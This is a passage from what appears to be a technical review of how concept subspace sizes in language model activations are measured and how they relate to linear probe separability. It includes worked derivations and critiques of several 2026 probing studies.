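If there is little noise, the AUC for telling the larger value from the smaller one is therefore 1 for the pair the probe was trained on, 0.5 for pairs a quarter of the way round, and 0 for pairs on the opposite side. Someone who tested only distant pairs might conclude that the model does not represent the quantity.

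A 2026 experiment gave Llama 3.2 1B lists of random integers with a chosen mean and spread, and the model's predictions for the next number came to match both. At layer 15, the average activations for different means formed a curve, and those for different spreads formed another, roughly at right angles to the first. Probes could tell the means apart well at every layer, but a probe trained on two neighbouring means worked only for means close to them. The probe's direction turned gradually as the mean changed, so the mean corresponds to a family of probe directions.

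An independent replication, also from 2026, reproduced the curves and the local transfer but failed to reproduce one of the main numbers. The original experiment interpolated between probes for different means and found that the result closely matched a probe trained on an intermediate mean. In the replication, the cosine similarities between interpolated and trained probes were much lower. They stayed low when the replicator ran the original code, even though the probes were about as accurate as the published ones. Probe directions seem to change with the value, but the evidence that they change smoothly enough to interpolate is weaker than the original figures suggest.

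In the original experiment, the number of dimensions that the family of probe directions mainly occupied changed sharply at the final layer. When the replicator fitted the same kind of probe with a different optimiser (the procedure that searches for the best weights), the change disappeared, and the directions mainly occupied a few dimensions at every layer. Standardising the activations before fitting brought back part of the change. A sharp change in subspace size between layers can therefore come from how the probes were fitted, and checking for this by refitting them with a second optimiser takes little effort.

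### Relations between things

Tang and colleagues measured a concept with many more values. Each prompt gave Llama-3-8B twelve examples of one of 34 relations, such as countries with their capitals, followed by a new item to complete. They took the activations from the last token at layer 30 and computed their covariance with the unembedding vectors of the correct answers. They then counted how many directions it took to account for 98% of the total squared covariance.

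The main run gave a subspace of 73 dimensions out of 4,096. Varying the number of examples in the prompt gave 68 to 74. Using more prompts to estimate the subspace lowered the count from 69 to 61, where it levelled off, so some of the dimensions found with fewer prompts were probably noise. Tang and colleagues summarise the range as 60 to 70. In Qwen2.5-7B, the same procedure gave 45 dimensions out of 3,584 at layer 27.

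These counts are larger than the number of relations, although the class means of 34 relations can span at most 33 dimensions. They are larger because the method compares activations with the unembedding vectors of the answers, and so measures a subspace for relations and answers together. For example, "Paris" and "Rome" are answers to the same question about capitals but have different unembedding vectors, so directions that distinguish them count towards the total.

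### Hierarchies

In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) studied chains such as Osaka, Japan, Eastern Asia, Asia, as well as hierarchies of people, organisations, organisms and research topics. For each level, they estimated a linear map from the activation for the child (Osaka) to the activation for its parent (Japan) at a later layer. They then inverted the map to get one direction for each parent, and predicted the parent whose direction best matched the child's activation.

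An exact inverse would amplify noise, so Sakata and colleagues limited the inverse to rank k and tried different values of k. They chose the k with the best average of two scores: prediction accuracy, and how often adding and subtracting the directions changed the model's own answer as intended. The best k was 128 in a model of width 3,072, 160 and 192 in two models of width 4,096, and 256 in a model of width 5,120, or between 3.9% and 5% of the width. They describe the result as roughly 150 to 250 dimensions.

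The best k may be larger than the smallest sufficient k, since accuracy might be almost as good at a much lower rank. A low rank may also help partly by discarding noise, because the researchers estimated each map from only eight examples. More examples could therefore change the best k for the same model.

The directions used for prediction can also span fewer dimensions than k. The dataset for people had 35 occupations, such as soccer player, in 6 groups, such as athlete. With one direction per parent, the occupation directions span at most 35 dimensions and the group directions at most 6, even when k is 160. The subspaces also differed between domains, so no single set of 160 dimensions represents hierarchy across all of them. The reported size is best read as a setting of the map that worked well on average over levels and domains.

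### Language identity

Some of the smallest and largest subspaces reported are for the language a text is in. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) built two such subspaces from activations at the last token of the prompt, using maths problems in 11 languages. The first came from the average activation for each language, which allows at most ten dimensions. For the second, they subtracted from each activation the average over all translations of the same problem, rescaled the remainder to length 1, and took the principal components, which can number more than ten.

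They then measured how much of the difference between two translations lay inside the subspace, as a share of the difference's squared length. At layer 18 of Qwen2.5-7B (width 3,584), ten components captured 47.9% on held-out problems. A hundred components captured 74.0%, compared with 2.8% for a hundred random dimensions. Ten dimensions would capture everything if switching between any two given languages, such as from German to French, always added the same vector. More than half of the difference therefore depends on the problem as well as the languages. Some of the difference may have little to do with language identity, since translation also changes the wording and how the text splits into tokens.

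In all four models, the share also changed with depth, falling to a minimum between 51% and 67% of the way through the network and then rising. On a second set of problems, the ten dimensions from the language averages captured only 24% to 45% at the minimum. Using a variance threshold would probably give the most dimensions in these middle layers, although the number of languages is the same in every layer.

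After Punglia and colleagues removed either subspace, new probes still identified the language with over 99.7% accuracy. For the subspace built from averages, this may be because they estimated the subspaces on one set of problems and trained the probes on another. The same kind of mismatch let probes identify speakers after erasure in HuBERT, and it is a simpler explanation than language occupying far more dimensions.

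The largest count comes from Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *There Is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality for Embedding Space Structure*. They trained small four-layer encoders, which turn a text into a vector, on up to 100 languages, and computed a participation ratio from the differences between translations. The ratio grew with the number of languages and reached about 50% of the width.

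Their formula differs from the standard one. It uses the singular values sᵢ of the matrix of differences, instead of the variances, which are proportional to their squares:

(s₁ + s₂ + …)² / (s₁² + s₂² + …).

Taking square roots gives small components more weight. For the earlier example of one component with variance 100 and a hundred with variance 1, the standard participation ratio is 4.0, but the square-root version gives 110²/200 = 60.5. The standard formula would therefore give less than half the width, perhaps much less. Models trained on more languages were also trained on more text, which may account for part of the growth.

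Bafna and colleagues also proved that far fewer dimensions could be enough. In their construction, every text has a vector for its meaning and, in separate dimensions, a vector of length 1 for its language. They showed that 30 dimensions can hold 7,000 language vectors whose pairwise cosine similarities all lie between 0.9 and 0.99, whereas the means of 7,000 classes could span up to 6,999 dimensions. A linear probe can still pick out any language by using its vector as the weights, because that language scores 1 and every other scores at most 0.99. However, a gap of 0.01 leaves little room for noise, and a trained network might use more dimensions to keep languages further apart.

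### Number of values or counting method?

The last column of the table gives the maximum number of dimensions the class means could span, which is one less than the number of values. If the number of values determined the size, the reported sizes should increase with it.

| Concept | Model and layer | Width | Counting method | Reported size | Limit for class means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning or recall | Qwen3-0.6B, 18 | 1,024 | Difference of means against a full probe | 1 | 1 |
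| Day of the week | GPT-2 small, 7 | 768 | Circle in an autoencoder cluster | 2, or 3 with strength | 6 |
| Month | GPT-2 small, 7 | 768 | Circle in an autoencoder cluster | 2, or 3 with strength | 11 |
| 34 relations | Llama-3-8B, 30 | 4,096 | 98% of covariance with answers | 61–74 | 33 |
| 34 relations | Qwen2.5-7B, 27 | 3,584 | 98% of covariance with answers | 45 | 33 |
| French or Spanish answer | Llama-3-8B, 30 | 4,096 | 98% of covariance with answers | 92 | 1 |
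| Hierarchies | Llama 3.2 3B, 12 | 3,072 | Best rank for an inverse map | 128 | Differs by level |
| Hierarchies | Llama 3.1 8B, 12 | 4,096 | Best rank for an inverse map | 160 | Differs by level |
| Hierarchies | Qwen3 8B, 20 | 4,096 | Best rank for an inverse map | 192 | Differs by level |
| Hierarchies | Qwen3 14B, 25 | 5,120 | Best rank for an inverse map | 256 | Differs by level |
| 11 languages | Qwen2.5-7B, 18 | 3,584 | Language averages | At most 10 | 10 |
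| 11 languages | Qwen2.5-7B, 18 | 3,584 | Components that capture 74% of translation differences | 100 | 10 |
| Up to 100 languages | Four-layer encoders, output | Size given as a share | Participation ratio of singular values | Up to half the width | 99 |

Tang and colleagues provide the clearest test of whether a concept's number of values affects its measured size, because they used the same method on two concepts at the same layer of the same model. In the French or Spanish task, the prompt gave examples such as "water" with "eau", and the model had to work out which language to answer in. This concept has only two values, yet the method counted 92 directions for it, compared with 73 for the 34 relations. The answers were many different French and Spanish words, and the method counts directions that distinguish the words as well as the one that distinguishes the languages. The variety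 of the answers probably affects the count more than the number of concept values does.

The measured size of the same concept can vary greatly with the method. For 11 languages at layer 18 of Qwen2.5-7B, the language averages span at most ten dimensions, while a hundred components still leave out a quarter of the difference between translations. For the choice between French and Spanish, counting class means would have given a size of 1 instead of 92.

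The model matters too, though apparently less. The count for relations was 1.6 times as large in Llama-3-8B as in Qwen2.5-7B, and the counts for hierarchies differed by at most a factor of two, roughly in line with model width.

The counting method seems to explain most of the spread in the table, so the counts of 73 dimensions for relations and 160 for hierarchies don't show that hierarchies are the more complex concept. The number of values a concept can take also limits any count based on class means, and the growth in the multilingual encoders is some evidence that it affects other counts too.

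These studies don't show exactly how much of the variation in size comes from the number of values and how much from the counting method, because none of them varied both together. A better experiment would apply every counting method to concepts with 2, 7 and 34 values, and to shuffled labels, at one layer of one model. Using the same total number of examples and equally varied texts for each concept would help separate the two effects.

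## Why subspace size should affect separability

Published sizes depend heavily on the counting method, so we have to decide which size to compare with separability. "Size" can mean the number of dimensions in which the classes differ (the size of the concept subspace), the number in which examples of the same class vary (the within-class spread), or the width of the model. In a model of width 4,096, true and false statements about cities might differ along a single direction, while the true statements vary in city, country and wording, which could take hundreds of dimensions. These three quantities affect separability differently, and their effects also depend on the number of examples.

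### Extra dimensions with unlimited data

Adding dimensions to the activations cannot lower the AUC of the best linear probe, because the probe can give the new dimensions zero weight. It can raise the AUC if the class means differ along the new dimensions.

The gain is easy to calculate for independent dimensions. Suppose there are k of them, each with a standard deviation of 1 within a class, and the two class means are 0.5 apart along each one. The best weights are all equal, so the score is just the sum of the coordinates. The class means of this sum are 0.5k apart and its standard deviation is √k, so d′ = 0.5√k. AUC is Φ(d′/√2), as before:

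| Dimensions k | d′ | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 2 | 0.92 |
| 64 | 4 | 0.998 |

The concept in this example has one dimension, and it appears to have 64 only because of the choice of axes. If we rotate the 64 coordinates so that the first axis points along (1, 1, …, 1), the class means are 4 apart on the first coordinate and equal on the other 63. The example therefore doesn't show that concepts with larger subspaces are easier to separate.

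The same is true of any two Gaussian classes with equal covariance Σ, because their log-odds depend only on the LDA score. *Classification of high-dimensional data with spiked covariance matrix structure* (2021) notes that thresholding this score gives the best possible classifier, linear or not. Such a concept has size 1 however separable it is. If a method finds a larger size for a yes/no concept, something else must be responsible.

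### Why a yes/no concept can have a larger size

One possible cause is that the concept has subtypes with different directions, as truth does for affirmative and negated statements. Suppose there are k equally common subtypes. In each, the class means are 2 apart along a direction of its own, perpendicular to the others, and equal along the rest. The standard deviation within each class of a subtype is 1 in every direction. LDA again gives equal weights to all k directions. The means of the summed score are now only 2 apart, because each example shifts along one direction, but the standard deviation is still √k. So d′ = 2/√k, which falls as k grows:

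| Directions k | AUC if every example shifts by 2 along all k | AUC if each example shifts by 2 along one of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.76 |
| 16 | 1.000 | 0.64 |

A rotation reduces the case in the middle column to one dimension, but not the case in the last column, because there the differences between matched pairs span k dimensions in any coordinate system. So if a yes/no concept has several dimensions because its direction varies between examples, we should expect it to be less linearly separable when its subspace is larger.

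Concept directions do vary in practice. Chun, Polo and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had Ministral 3 8B Reasoning evaluate nested expressions such as "(True and False) or (True xor True)" one operation at a time. The direction that separated true from false results for the operation being solved changed from one operation to the next, but the directions for the operation's left and right inputs hardly changed. Training a single probe on the results of all the operations would therefore resemble the case in the last column of the table.

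Mixing datasets can have the same effect as subtypes. *Challenges of Big Data analysis* (Fan, Han and Liu, 2013) points out that large datasets often combine sources whose subpopulations have their own features. If a concept has one direction in news articles and another in chat messages, pooling the two sources gives the concept a second dimension that it lacks in either source alone.

Unequal covariances can also increase the subspace size, because a method based on nonlinear probes may include directions in which the classes differ only in spread. A linear probe gains little from such directions, so the subspace can grow while linear separability stays the same. The remaining common cause is too few examples, which adds random errors to the estimated directions.

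### Uninformative dimensions with limited data

Limited data isn't enough to determine which dimensions a probe should give zero weight, so dimensions with no information about the concept lower its accuracy. We can calculate how much for a difference-of-means probe. Suppose the two classes are Gaussian with variance 1 in each of p dimensions, their means are a distance Δ apart, and there are n training examples per class.

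1. The average of n examples differs from the true class mean by a random error with variance 1/n in each dimension. The probe's weights are the difference between two such averages, so w = δ + e, where δ is the true difference of means and the error e has variance 2/n in each dimension.
2. The squared length of e is about 2p/n. In many dimensions, e is nearly perpendicular to δ, so the squared length of w is about Δ² + 2p/n.
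3. The probe puts its threshold halfway between the estimated means. The distance from a true class mean to the hyperplane is then about w·δ/(2‖w‖), and w·δ is about Δ².
4. New examples vary along w with a standard deviation of 1, so the probability that one falls on the correct side is

accuracy ≈ Φ((Δ²/2) / √(Δ² + 2p/n)).

For classes of equal size, this agrees with a theorem that Fan and Fan (2008) proved in *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules*. With unlimited data, the term 2p/n vanishes and accuracy is Φ(Δ/2), whatever the number of dimensions. For Δ = 2, that is 84%, and the formula gives:

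| Dimensions p | 100 examples per class | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| 100 | 79% | 84% | 84% |
| 1,000 | 66% | 79% | 84% |
| 4,096 | 59% | 72% | 82% |

The classes are equally far apart in every cell, but the probe does worse in the lower left because its weights are mostly error. At p = 4,096 and n = 100, the error e is about nine units long, while the true difference is two. The two lengths are equal when n = 2p/Δ², which is 2,048 examples per class here. Accuracy is then 76%.

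Fan and Fan also simulated the effect. They used 4,500 dimensions, of which about 90 carried any information, and 30 training examples per class. Their classifier was a difference of means with each coordinate rescaled by its variance:

| Coordinates used | Error rate |
|---|---|
| All 4,500 | 25.2% |
| The best number, ranked by a t-test on the training data | 1.3% |
| The best number, ranked by their true shifts | 0.2% |
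| One random direction through all 4,500 | 49.9% |

Random directions separate classes poorly because they are nearly perpendicular to the difference between the class means. If the means are Δ apart in p dimensions, their projections onto a random direction are typically only about Δ/√p apart, or 0.03 for Δ = 2 and p = 4,096.

Dropping coordinates worked well because the simulation put the information in a small number of them. In a language model, a concept's direction may have small components in all 4,096 entries of the activation, and then no small set of entries would isolate it. Keeping only the leading principal components would reduce p, but could discard the concept if its direction accounts for little variance.

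LDA has this problem too. When there are more dimensions than examples, the estimate of Σ has no inverse, and LDA needs a substitute such as a pseudo-inverse. The 2021 paper on spiked covariance matrices cites a proof that LDA with a pseudo-inverse can do no better than guessing in this case, and that a rule that ignores correlations typically does better. Even when Σ is known exactly, noise in the estimated means can reduce LDA to guessing.

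This affects layer profiles. If one layer's activations vary in 100 dimensions and another's in 4,096, a probe with 100 examples per class would score 79% at the first and 59% at the second, even though the best possible probes are equally good. Refitting with 10,000 examples shrinks the gap to two points, which shows that the probes had too few examples. *When predict can also explain* (2024) uses the same effect to test models of brain activity. If two models both contain the right variables but one also contains superfluous noise, a classifier trained on a few examples does worse on the noisier model.

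### When more within-class dimensions help

In another theory, classes that vary in more dimensions are easier to learn from a few examples. Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024) describe it in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*. They found that it closely predicted the errors of difference-of-means classifiers trained on an image network's activations for one, two or five images per class. *Neural Representational Geometry of Concepts in Large Language Models* applies the same theory to the layers of Llama-3-8B.

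This seems to contradict the previous table, but the two calculations hold different things fixed. If the within-class covariance is Σ instead of the identity, the derivation above gives

accuracy ≈ Φ((Δ²/2) / √(δᵀΣδ + (2/n) tr Σ²)).

The term tr Σ² is the sum of the squared variances along the principal components. By the definition of the participation ratio PR, it equals (tr Σ)²/PR. If each new dimension brings its own variance of 1, the total variance tr Σ grows along with PR, tr Σ² rises, and accuracy falls. If the total stays fixed and spreads over more dimensions, tr Σ² falls and accuracy rises. With Δ = 2 and 20 examples per class:

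| Within-class dimensions | Variance of 1 in each | Total variance of 10, shared equally |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81% | 81% |
| 100 | 70% | 99.8% |

When a fixed amount of variance is spread over more dimensions, less of it lies along the concept direction. A new example's variation also becomes closer to perpendicular to the errors in the probe's weights, so those errors affect the example's score less. Li and colleagues measure distances between classes relative to the classes' total spread, which corresponds to the last column.

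Either situation could occur in a language model. Layer normalisation gives all activations a similar length, so a layer whose normalised activations use more dimensions must have less variance in each. The residual stream has no such limit before normalisation, and its activations often grow in length with depth. A participation ratio alone therefore doesn't predict whether a layer will be easy to probe. An experimenter also needs the total within-class variance and the distance between the class means.

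### How many classes a layer can separate

The calculations so far concern one concept, but a layer has to keep many classes apart at once. Manifold capacity theory gives the number it can separate. The manifold of a class is the set of all activations its examples can produce, such as the activations for every possible text about dogs. Suppose each of P classes in N dimensions gets a random yes/no label, and a hyperplane has to put every manifold entirely on the correct side. The capacity is the largest ratio P/N at which such a hyperplane usually exists.

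If each class is a single point, Cover's theorem gives a capacity of 2, so N dimensions can separate about 2N classes. Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017), in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*, derive the opposite extreme, in which each class extends without limit in D directions of its own:

1. The weight vector must be perpendicular to every direction in which a class extends. If it were not, moving far enough in that direction would take an example across the hyperplane.
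2. P classes with D directions each rule out PD dimensions, which leaves N − PD for the weights.
3. Within the remaining dimensions, each class is a single point, because all of its variation lies in the dimensions that the weights ignore.
4. By Cover's theorem, N − PD dimensions can separate about 2(N − PD) points. Setting P = 2(N − PD) and solving for P gives

P = N/(D + ½).

At N = 4,096 and D = 10, the limit is 390 classes instead of 8,192. Those 390 classes rule out 3,900 dimensions, and the remaining 196 can separate about 392 points.

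Real classes have a finite size, so their capacity lies between these extremes. In an earlier paper, *Linear Readout of Object Manifolds* (2015), the same researchers calculated the capacity for lines and for balls of radius R, measured relative to the typical length of a class centre. For lines it is

P/N = 1 / (½ + (2/π) arctan R).

At R = 1, this equals 1, half the capacity for points. The reason is that the two ends of a random line of this length are statistically independent, and a hyperplane that puts both ends on the correct side does the same for everything between them. Separating P lines is then as hard as separating 2P random points. For balls with R = 1, the capacity is 2/(D + 1). At width 4,096, the formulas give:

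| Radius R | Lines (D = 1) | Balls with D = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,192 classes | 8,192 classes |
| 1 | 4,096 | 745 |
| Unlimited | 2,731 | 390 |

More within-class dimensions therefore reduce capacity even at a fixed radius, although they helped the few-shot classifier at a fixed total variance. The effects differ because capacity requires every point of a class to be on the correct side, while few-shot accuracy depends on the typical points. As a ball of fixed radius gains dimensions, its most extreme point along a given weight vector lies further out, by a factor of about √D, but a typical point does not.

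The figure of 390 is probably too low for language models, because it was calculated for classes that each vary in their own random directions, whereas texts about dogs and texts about cats both vary in length, style and grammar. If all classes varied without limit in the same ten directions, the weights would have to avoid only those ten, and the layer could separate 2 × (4,096 − 10) = 8,172 classes. The limit also matters little for a single yes/no concept. With only two classes, each could vary without limit in 2,047 directions of its own and still leave two dimensions for the weights.

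### Measuring capacity in language models

To measure capacity on real activations, experimenters project them onto random subspaces of decreasing size. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) defines the critical dimension as the smallest number of random dimensions in which the classes stay separable at least half the time. Capacity is the number of classes divided by the critical dimension. Compact classes that lie far apart stay separable in a few dimensions, so their capacity is high. If 256 activations had random positions and random two-class labels, Cover's theorem would give a critical dimension of 128 and a capacity of 2/128, or about 0.016.

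The first application to transformers, *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* (2020), examined parts of speech and other word categories in BERT and similar models. When the experimenters masked a word and the model had to predict it, the capacity for its part of speech rose with depth, while the radius and dimension of the classes and the correlations between their centres fell. When the word was visible, all these trends reversed. The same concept can have a rising or a falling profile across layers, depending on whether the experimenter reads the representation of a masked or a visible word.

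Chun and colleagues measured capacity on 256 expressions as the Ministral model evaluated them. At layer 20, the capacity for an operation's result peaked just before the model output that result, then fell almost to the level for random labels. It rose again when a later operation used the result. A linear probe could still read the result with over 90% accuracy while the model performed the next two operations. Chun and colleagues conclude that the model makes a result easy to read only when a computation requires it, and otherwise stores it in a less accessible form to save room.

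A simpler explanation could account for part of the fall in capacity. Random projections preserve the directions along which the activations vary most. If the next operation adds variation, the within-class spread for the old result increases and its capacity drops, even if the gap between true and false stays the same. The added variation need not affect a probe, so the probe's accuracy stays high. Their finding that the separating direction changes between solving an operation and recalling it supports their account better than the fall in capacity does.

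Capacity also doesn't use a test set. Chun and colleagues present this as an advantage, since the result doesn't depend on how someone trained a probe. But capacity can only complement a held-out AUC, not replace it, because it describes only the activations in the sample and, as Li and colleagues note, does not directly measure performance on new examples.

### How many features a layer can store

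A model has to represent far more concepts than it has dimensions, so concepts have to share dimensions. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng prove bounds on how much sharing is possible. They assume that an activation is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature, and that at most k of the m features are active in any text. They also require that a separate linear probe can read each feature with error below ε, whichever other features are active.

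To show that many features fit, they use random directions. Give each feature a vector of length 1 whose d entries are +1/√d or −1/√d at random, and use the same vector as its probe. An active feature then adds 1 to its own probe's reading, and each other active feature adds a small error equal to the dot product of two random vectors. If every dot product is below ε/k in size, k of them cannot add up to more than ε. The chance that a given pair exceeds ε/k is at most 2exp(−dε²/(2k²)), and there are fewer than m²/2 pairs. Some choice of directions therefore works whenever

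m < exp(dε²/(4k²)).

For features that are either present or absent, ε = ½ is enough, because a threshold of ½ then separates the two cases. At width 4,096, the formula guarantees room for:

| Features active at once | Features the layer can store |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2 trillion |
| 4 | 9 million |
| 5 | 28,000 |
| 6 | 1,200 |

The number of features this formula guarantees grows exponentially with width but falls sharply as more of them are active together. With six active, it guarantees fewer than the 4,096 features that could be stored in perpendicular directions. Most texts probably involve more than six features, so the formula alone cannot explain how models store so many.

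However, it covers the worst case, in which all the errors push a reading the same way. In a typical text, some are positive and some negative. Each has a variance of about 1/N at width N, so the errors from k active features have a total variance of about k/N. The feature being read shifts the reading by 1, which gives d′ ≈ √(N/k). At width 4,096, the AUC is 0.998 with 256 active features and 0.92 with 1,024. The other active features add to the concept's within-class spread. They overlap less with the concept's probe in a wider model, which is a reason to expect higher separability there even when each concept still has only one direction.

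The worst-case guarantee cannot improve much for linear probes. Ignoring constant factors, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng prove that the width must be at least

(k²/log k) · log(m/k),

while k² log m is enough. The proof of the lower limit starts from the table of every probe's response to every feature. This table has rank at most d, and a table with ones on its diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have a high rank. If d is too small, some probe must respond noticeably to at least 2k other features. At least k of these responses have the same sign, and a text in which those k features are active together produces too large an error. The limit also holds for present-or-absent features read with a threshold.

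A width of about k log(m/k) is enough to read the features with a nonlinear method. Doubling the number of active features therefore roughly quadruples the width needed for linear probes, but only about doubles it for a nonlinear method.

A layer of width 4,096 that stores a million features has only 0.004 dimensions per feature, so concept subspaces must overlap. A concept with a larger subspace requires more width, but how much more depends on how many of its dimensions are active at once. If we treat each dimension as a feature, a concept with ten dimensions adds ten features to m. This has little effect on the width required by these bounds, which grows only with the logarithm of m. If a typical text activates just one of the ten, as it might when each day of the week has its own direction, k hardly changes. If every concept had ten dimensions and used all of them at once, k would be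 ten times as large, and linear probes would need up to about a hundred times the width.

The angle between two concept directions is a poor guide to whether the concepts interfere. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* constructs a case where all the feature directions are nearly parallel, yet linear probes read every feature accurately. As in the earlier example with cats and happiness, each probe only has to be nearly perpendicular to the directions of the other features. The construction requires long vectors. If all feature directions and probes have length close to 1, the feature directions must be nearly perpendicular for linear probes to read them accurately, but language models do not have to meet that length condition.

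## What measurements show about size and separability

In theory, separability can rise, fall or stay the same as the number of dimensions grows, depending on what the new dimensions contain and how many examples the probe has. Experimenters have tested this by restricting a probe to subspaces of different sizes at one layer, comparing layers, and comparing models of different widths.

### Answer correctness in 11 models

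In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked how many dimensions a probe needs to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Each question has a correct and an incorrect answer. Each model read a question followed by one of the answers, and the probe used the activation on the last token. Cross-validation kept all answers to the same question in one fold. At each model's best layer, a logistic regression probe on the full activation had an AUC between 0.80 and 0.97.

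To vary the size, they used partial least squares (PLS), which finds directions one at a time by their covariance with the label. They then trained a probe on the first k components:

| Model | Width | Best layer | AUC, full activation | AUC, 1 component | Best AUC (components) | AUC, 32 components |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | Last of 12 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.76 (3) | 0.62 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 1,024 | Last of 24 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.79 (3) | 0.68 |
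| GPT-2 Large | 1,280 | Last of 36 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.79 (3) | 0.67 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1,536 | 16 of 28 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.87 (8) | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 8 of 16 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.90 (4) | 0.81 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 15 of 26 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.86 (3) | 0.75 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3,072 | 12 of 28 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.92 (5) | 0.88 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3,584 | 20 of 28 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.90 (5) | 0.84 |
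| Mistral-7B | 4,096 | 23 of 32 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.90 (5) | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 16 of 32 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.93 (2) | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5,120 | 32 of 48 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.95 (2) | 0.94 |

Every model did best with two to eight components and worse with 32. Cho and colleagues conclude that correctness occupies two to eight dimensions.

However, the best number of PLS components, k, acts more like the penalty in logistic regression, which limits how closely the probe can fit its training data, than a count of the dimensions in which correct and incorrect answers differ. A linear probe on five components still combines them into one weight vector, and PLS can need several components to reach a single direction when features are correlated. The best k also changes with the procedure, since Qwen2-7B did best with five components in the main sweep but twelve in a separate sweep on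 the same questions. On three other datasets, its best k was two, three and five. On one of those, a set of science exam questions, a single component scored 0.963 and the best k scored 0.967.

Other results in the study suggest that a single direction separates the classes. Classifying activations by the nearer class mean worked about as well as a trained probe. Giving each class two or three centres instead of one lowered the AUC in Qwen2-7B by 2.7 and 1.6 points respectively, so the classes don't seem to divide into clusters. The boundary between two means is a hyperplane, which one direction and a threshold can describe, although Cho and colleagues contrast their low-dimensional subspace with a single direction in the residual stream.

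The direction that separates correct from incorrect answers depends on the dataset. A probe trained on TruthfulQA had an AUC of 0.18 to 0.47 on HaluEval, another collection of correct and incorrect answers, although probes trained on HaluEval reached about 0.98. The two datasets' directions were almost perpendicular, with an absolute cosine of 0.08. Separating correct from incorrect answers across both datasets could therefore need more dimensions than in either one alone.

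Cho and colleagues also ran causal checks. Adding the probe's direction to Qwen2-7B's activations, at strengths from −5 to 5, lowered the model's error rate from 61% to 52%, while adding a random direction changed it by less than a point. The effect was less convincing in Gemma-2-2B, where the probe's direction lowered the error rate by 2.8 points and a perpendicular control direction raised it by 4.5. In five models, erasing one direction with RLACE reduced the AUC to about 0.5, but Cho and colleagues acknowledge that this is expected for any yes/no concept.

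The paper bases its claim about causal rank on distributed alignment search (DAS). This method learns a k-dimensional subspace so that a prediction flips when the part of the activation in that subspace is swapped between a correct and an incorrect example. The best k was between one and five in the five models tested, so the paper concludes that the causal effect fits in at most five dimensions. But one dimension came within 0.011 AUC of the best k in every model, so the results fit a causal rank of one about equally well. The predictions also came from a classifier applied to stored activations, not from the language model, so the bound may not apply to what the model itself uses.

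### Why scores fall as dimensions are added

The first 32 PLS components include the first three, so adding components cannot lower the best achievable AUC. GPT-2's drop from 0.76 to 0.62 must come from fitting the probe on limited data or from how the experimenters scored it.

Having 32 dimensions instead of three is not enough to explain the drop. An AUC of 0.76 corresponds to a d′ of about 1. If the experimenter had chosen 32 directions without looking at the labels, and those directions contained all the information about correctness, the earlier formula would give an AUC of 0.73 to 0.75 for a difference-of-means probe trained on 250 to 650 examples per class. But PLS used the labels to choose its directions from 768 dimensions, so the later components could fit chance patterns in the training examples.

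Several of the study's other results support this explanation:

- The drop from the best k to 32 components was 0.14 in GPT-2, where the classes are close together, and 0.01 in Qwen2.5-14B, where they are far apart. Errors in the weights matter less when the true difference is large.
- A penalised probe on all 768 dimensions of GPT-2 scored 0.80 in the main comparison and 0.75 in another, so having many dimensions available does not by itself push the AUC down to 0.62.
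- With eight components in Qwen2-7B, the AUC rose from 0.64 with 10 labelled examples to 0.87 with 100 and 0.91 with 400.

Linear discriminant analysis did even worse on GPT-2, with an AUC of 0.55, while a single PLS component reached 0.72. Both methods produce one direction, so the difference can't be due to the number of dimensions. LDA estimates a 768-dimensional covariance matrix, which probably added a lot of error. Repeating the PLS sweep with several times as many questions would test the limited-data explanation. If that explanation is right, the curve should flatten beyond its peak.

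A scoring rule can produce the same kind of fall. Ghosh and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens*, studied whether a noun in context has a concrete sense, as in a roof damaged in a storm, or an abstract one, as in a "roof" on salaries. At each layer of four models, they took the difference between the mean activations for 2,256 sentences with concrete nouns and 2,116 with abstract ones. For each model, they stacked these differences into a matrix and used the span of its top k singular vectors as a subspace shared by all layers.

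Ghosh and Jiang tested the concreteness subspace on 500 pairs of sentences, with the same noun used literally in one sentence and figuratively in the other. One direction gave an AUC of about 0.90 from the middle layers onwards in all four models. Using two, three or four directions lowered the AUC in those layers. They conclude that later layers compress concreteness into a single direction and that further directions add noise.

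But they did not fit a new probe for each k. They averaged an activation's coordinates along the k directions, which gives every direction equal weight. Suppose the first direction has an AUC of 0.90 and the others contain no information about concreteness, vary independently and have the same spread. Averaging k coordinates then divides d′ by √k:

| Directions | AUC from averaging | AUC from the best weights |
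|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.90 |

Averaging can lower the score even if the extra directions are informative. The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, so the second coordinate might be higher for figurative uses and partly cancel the first.

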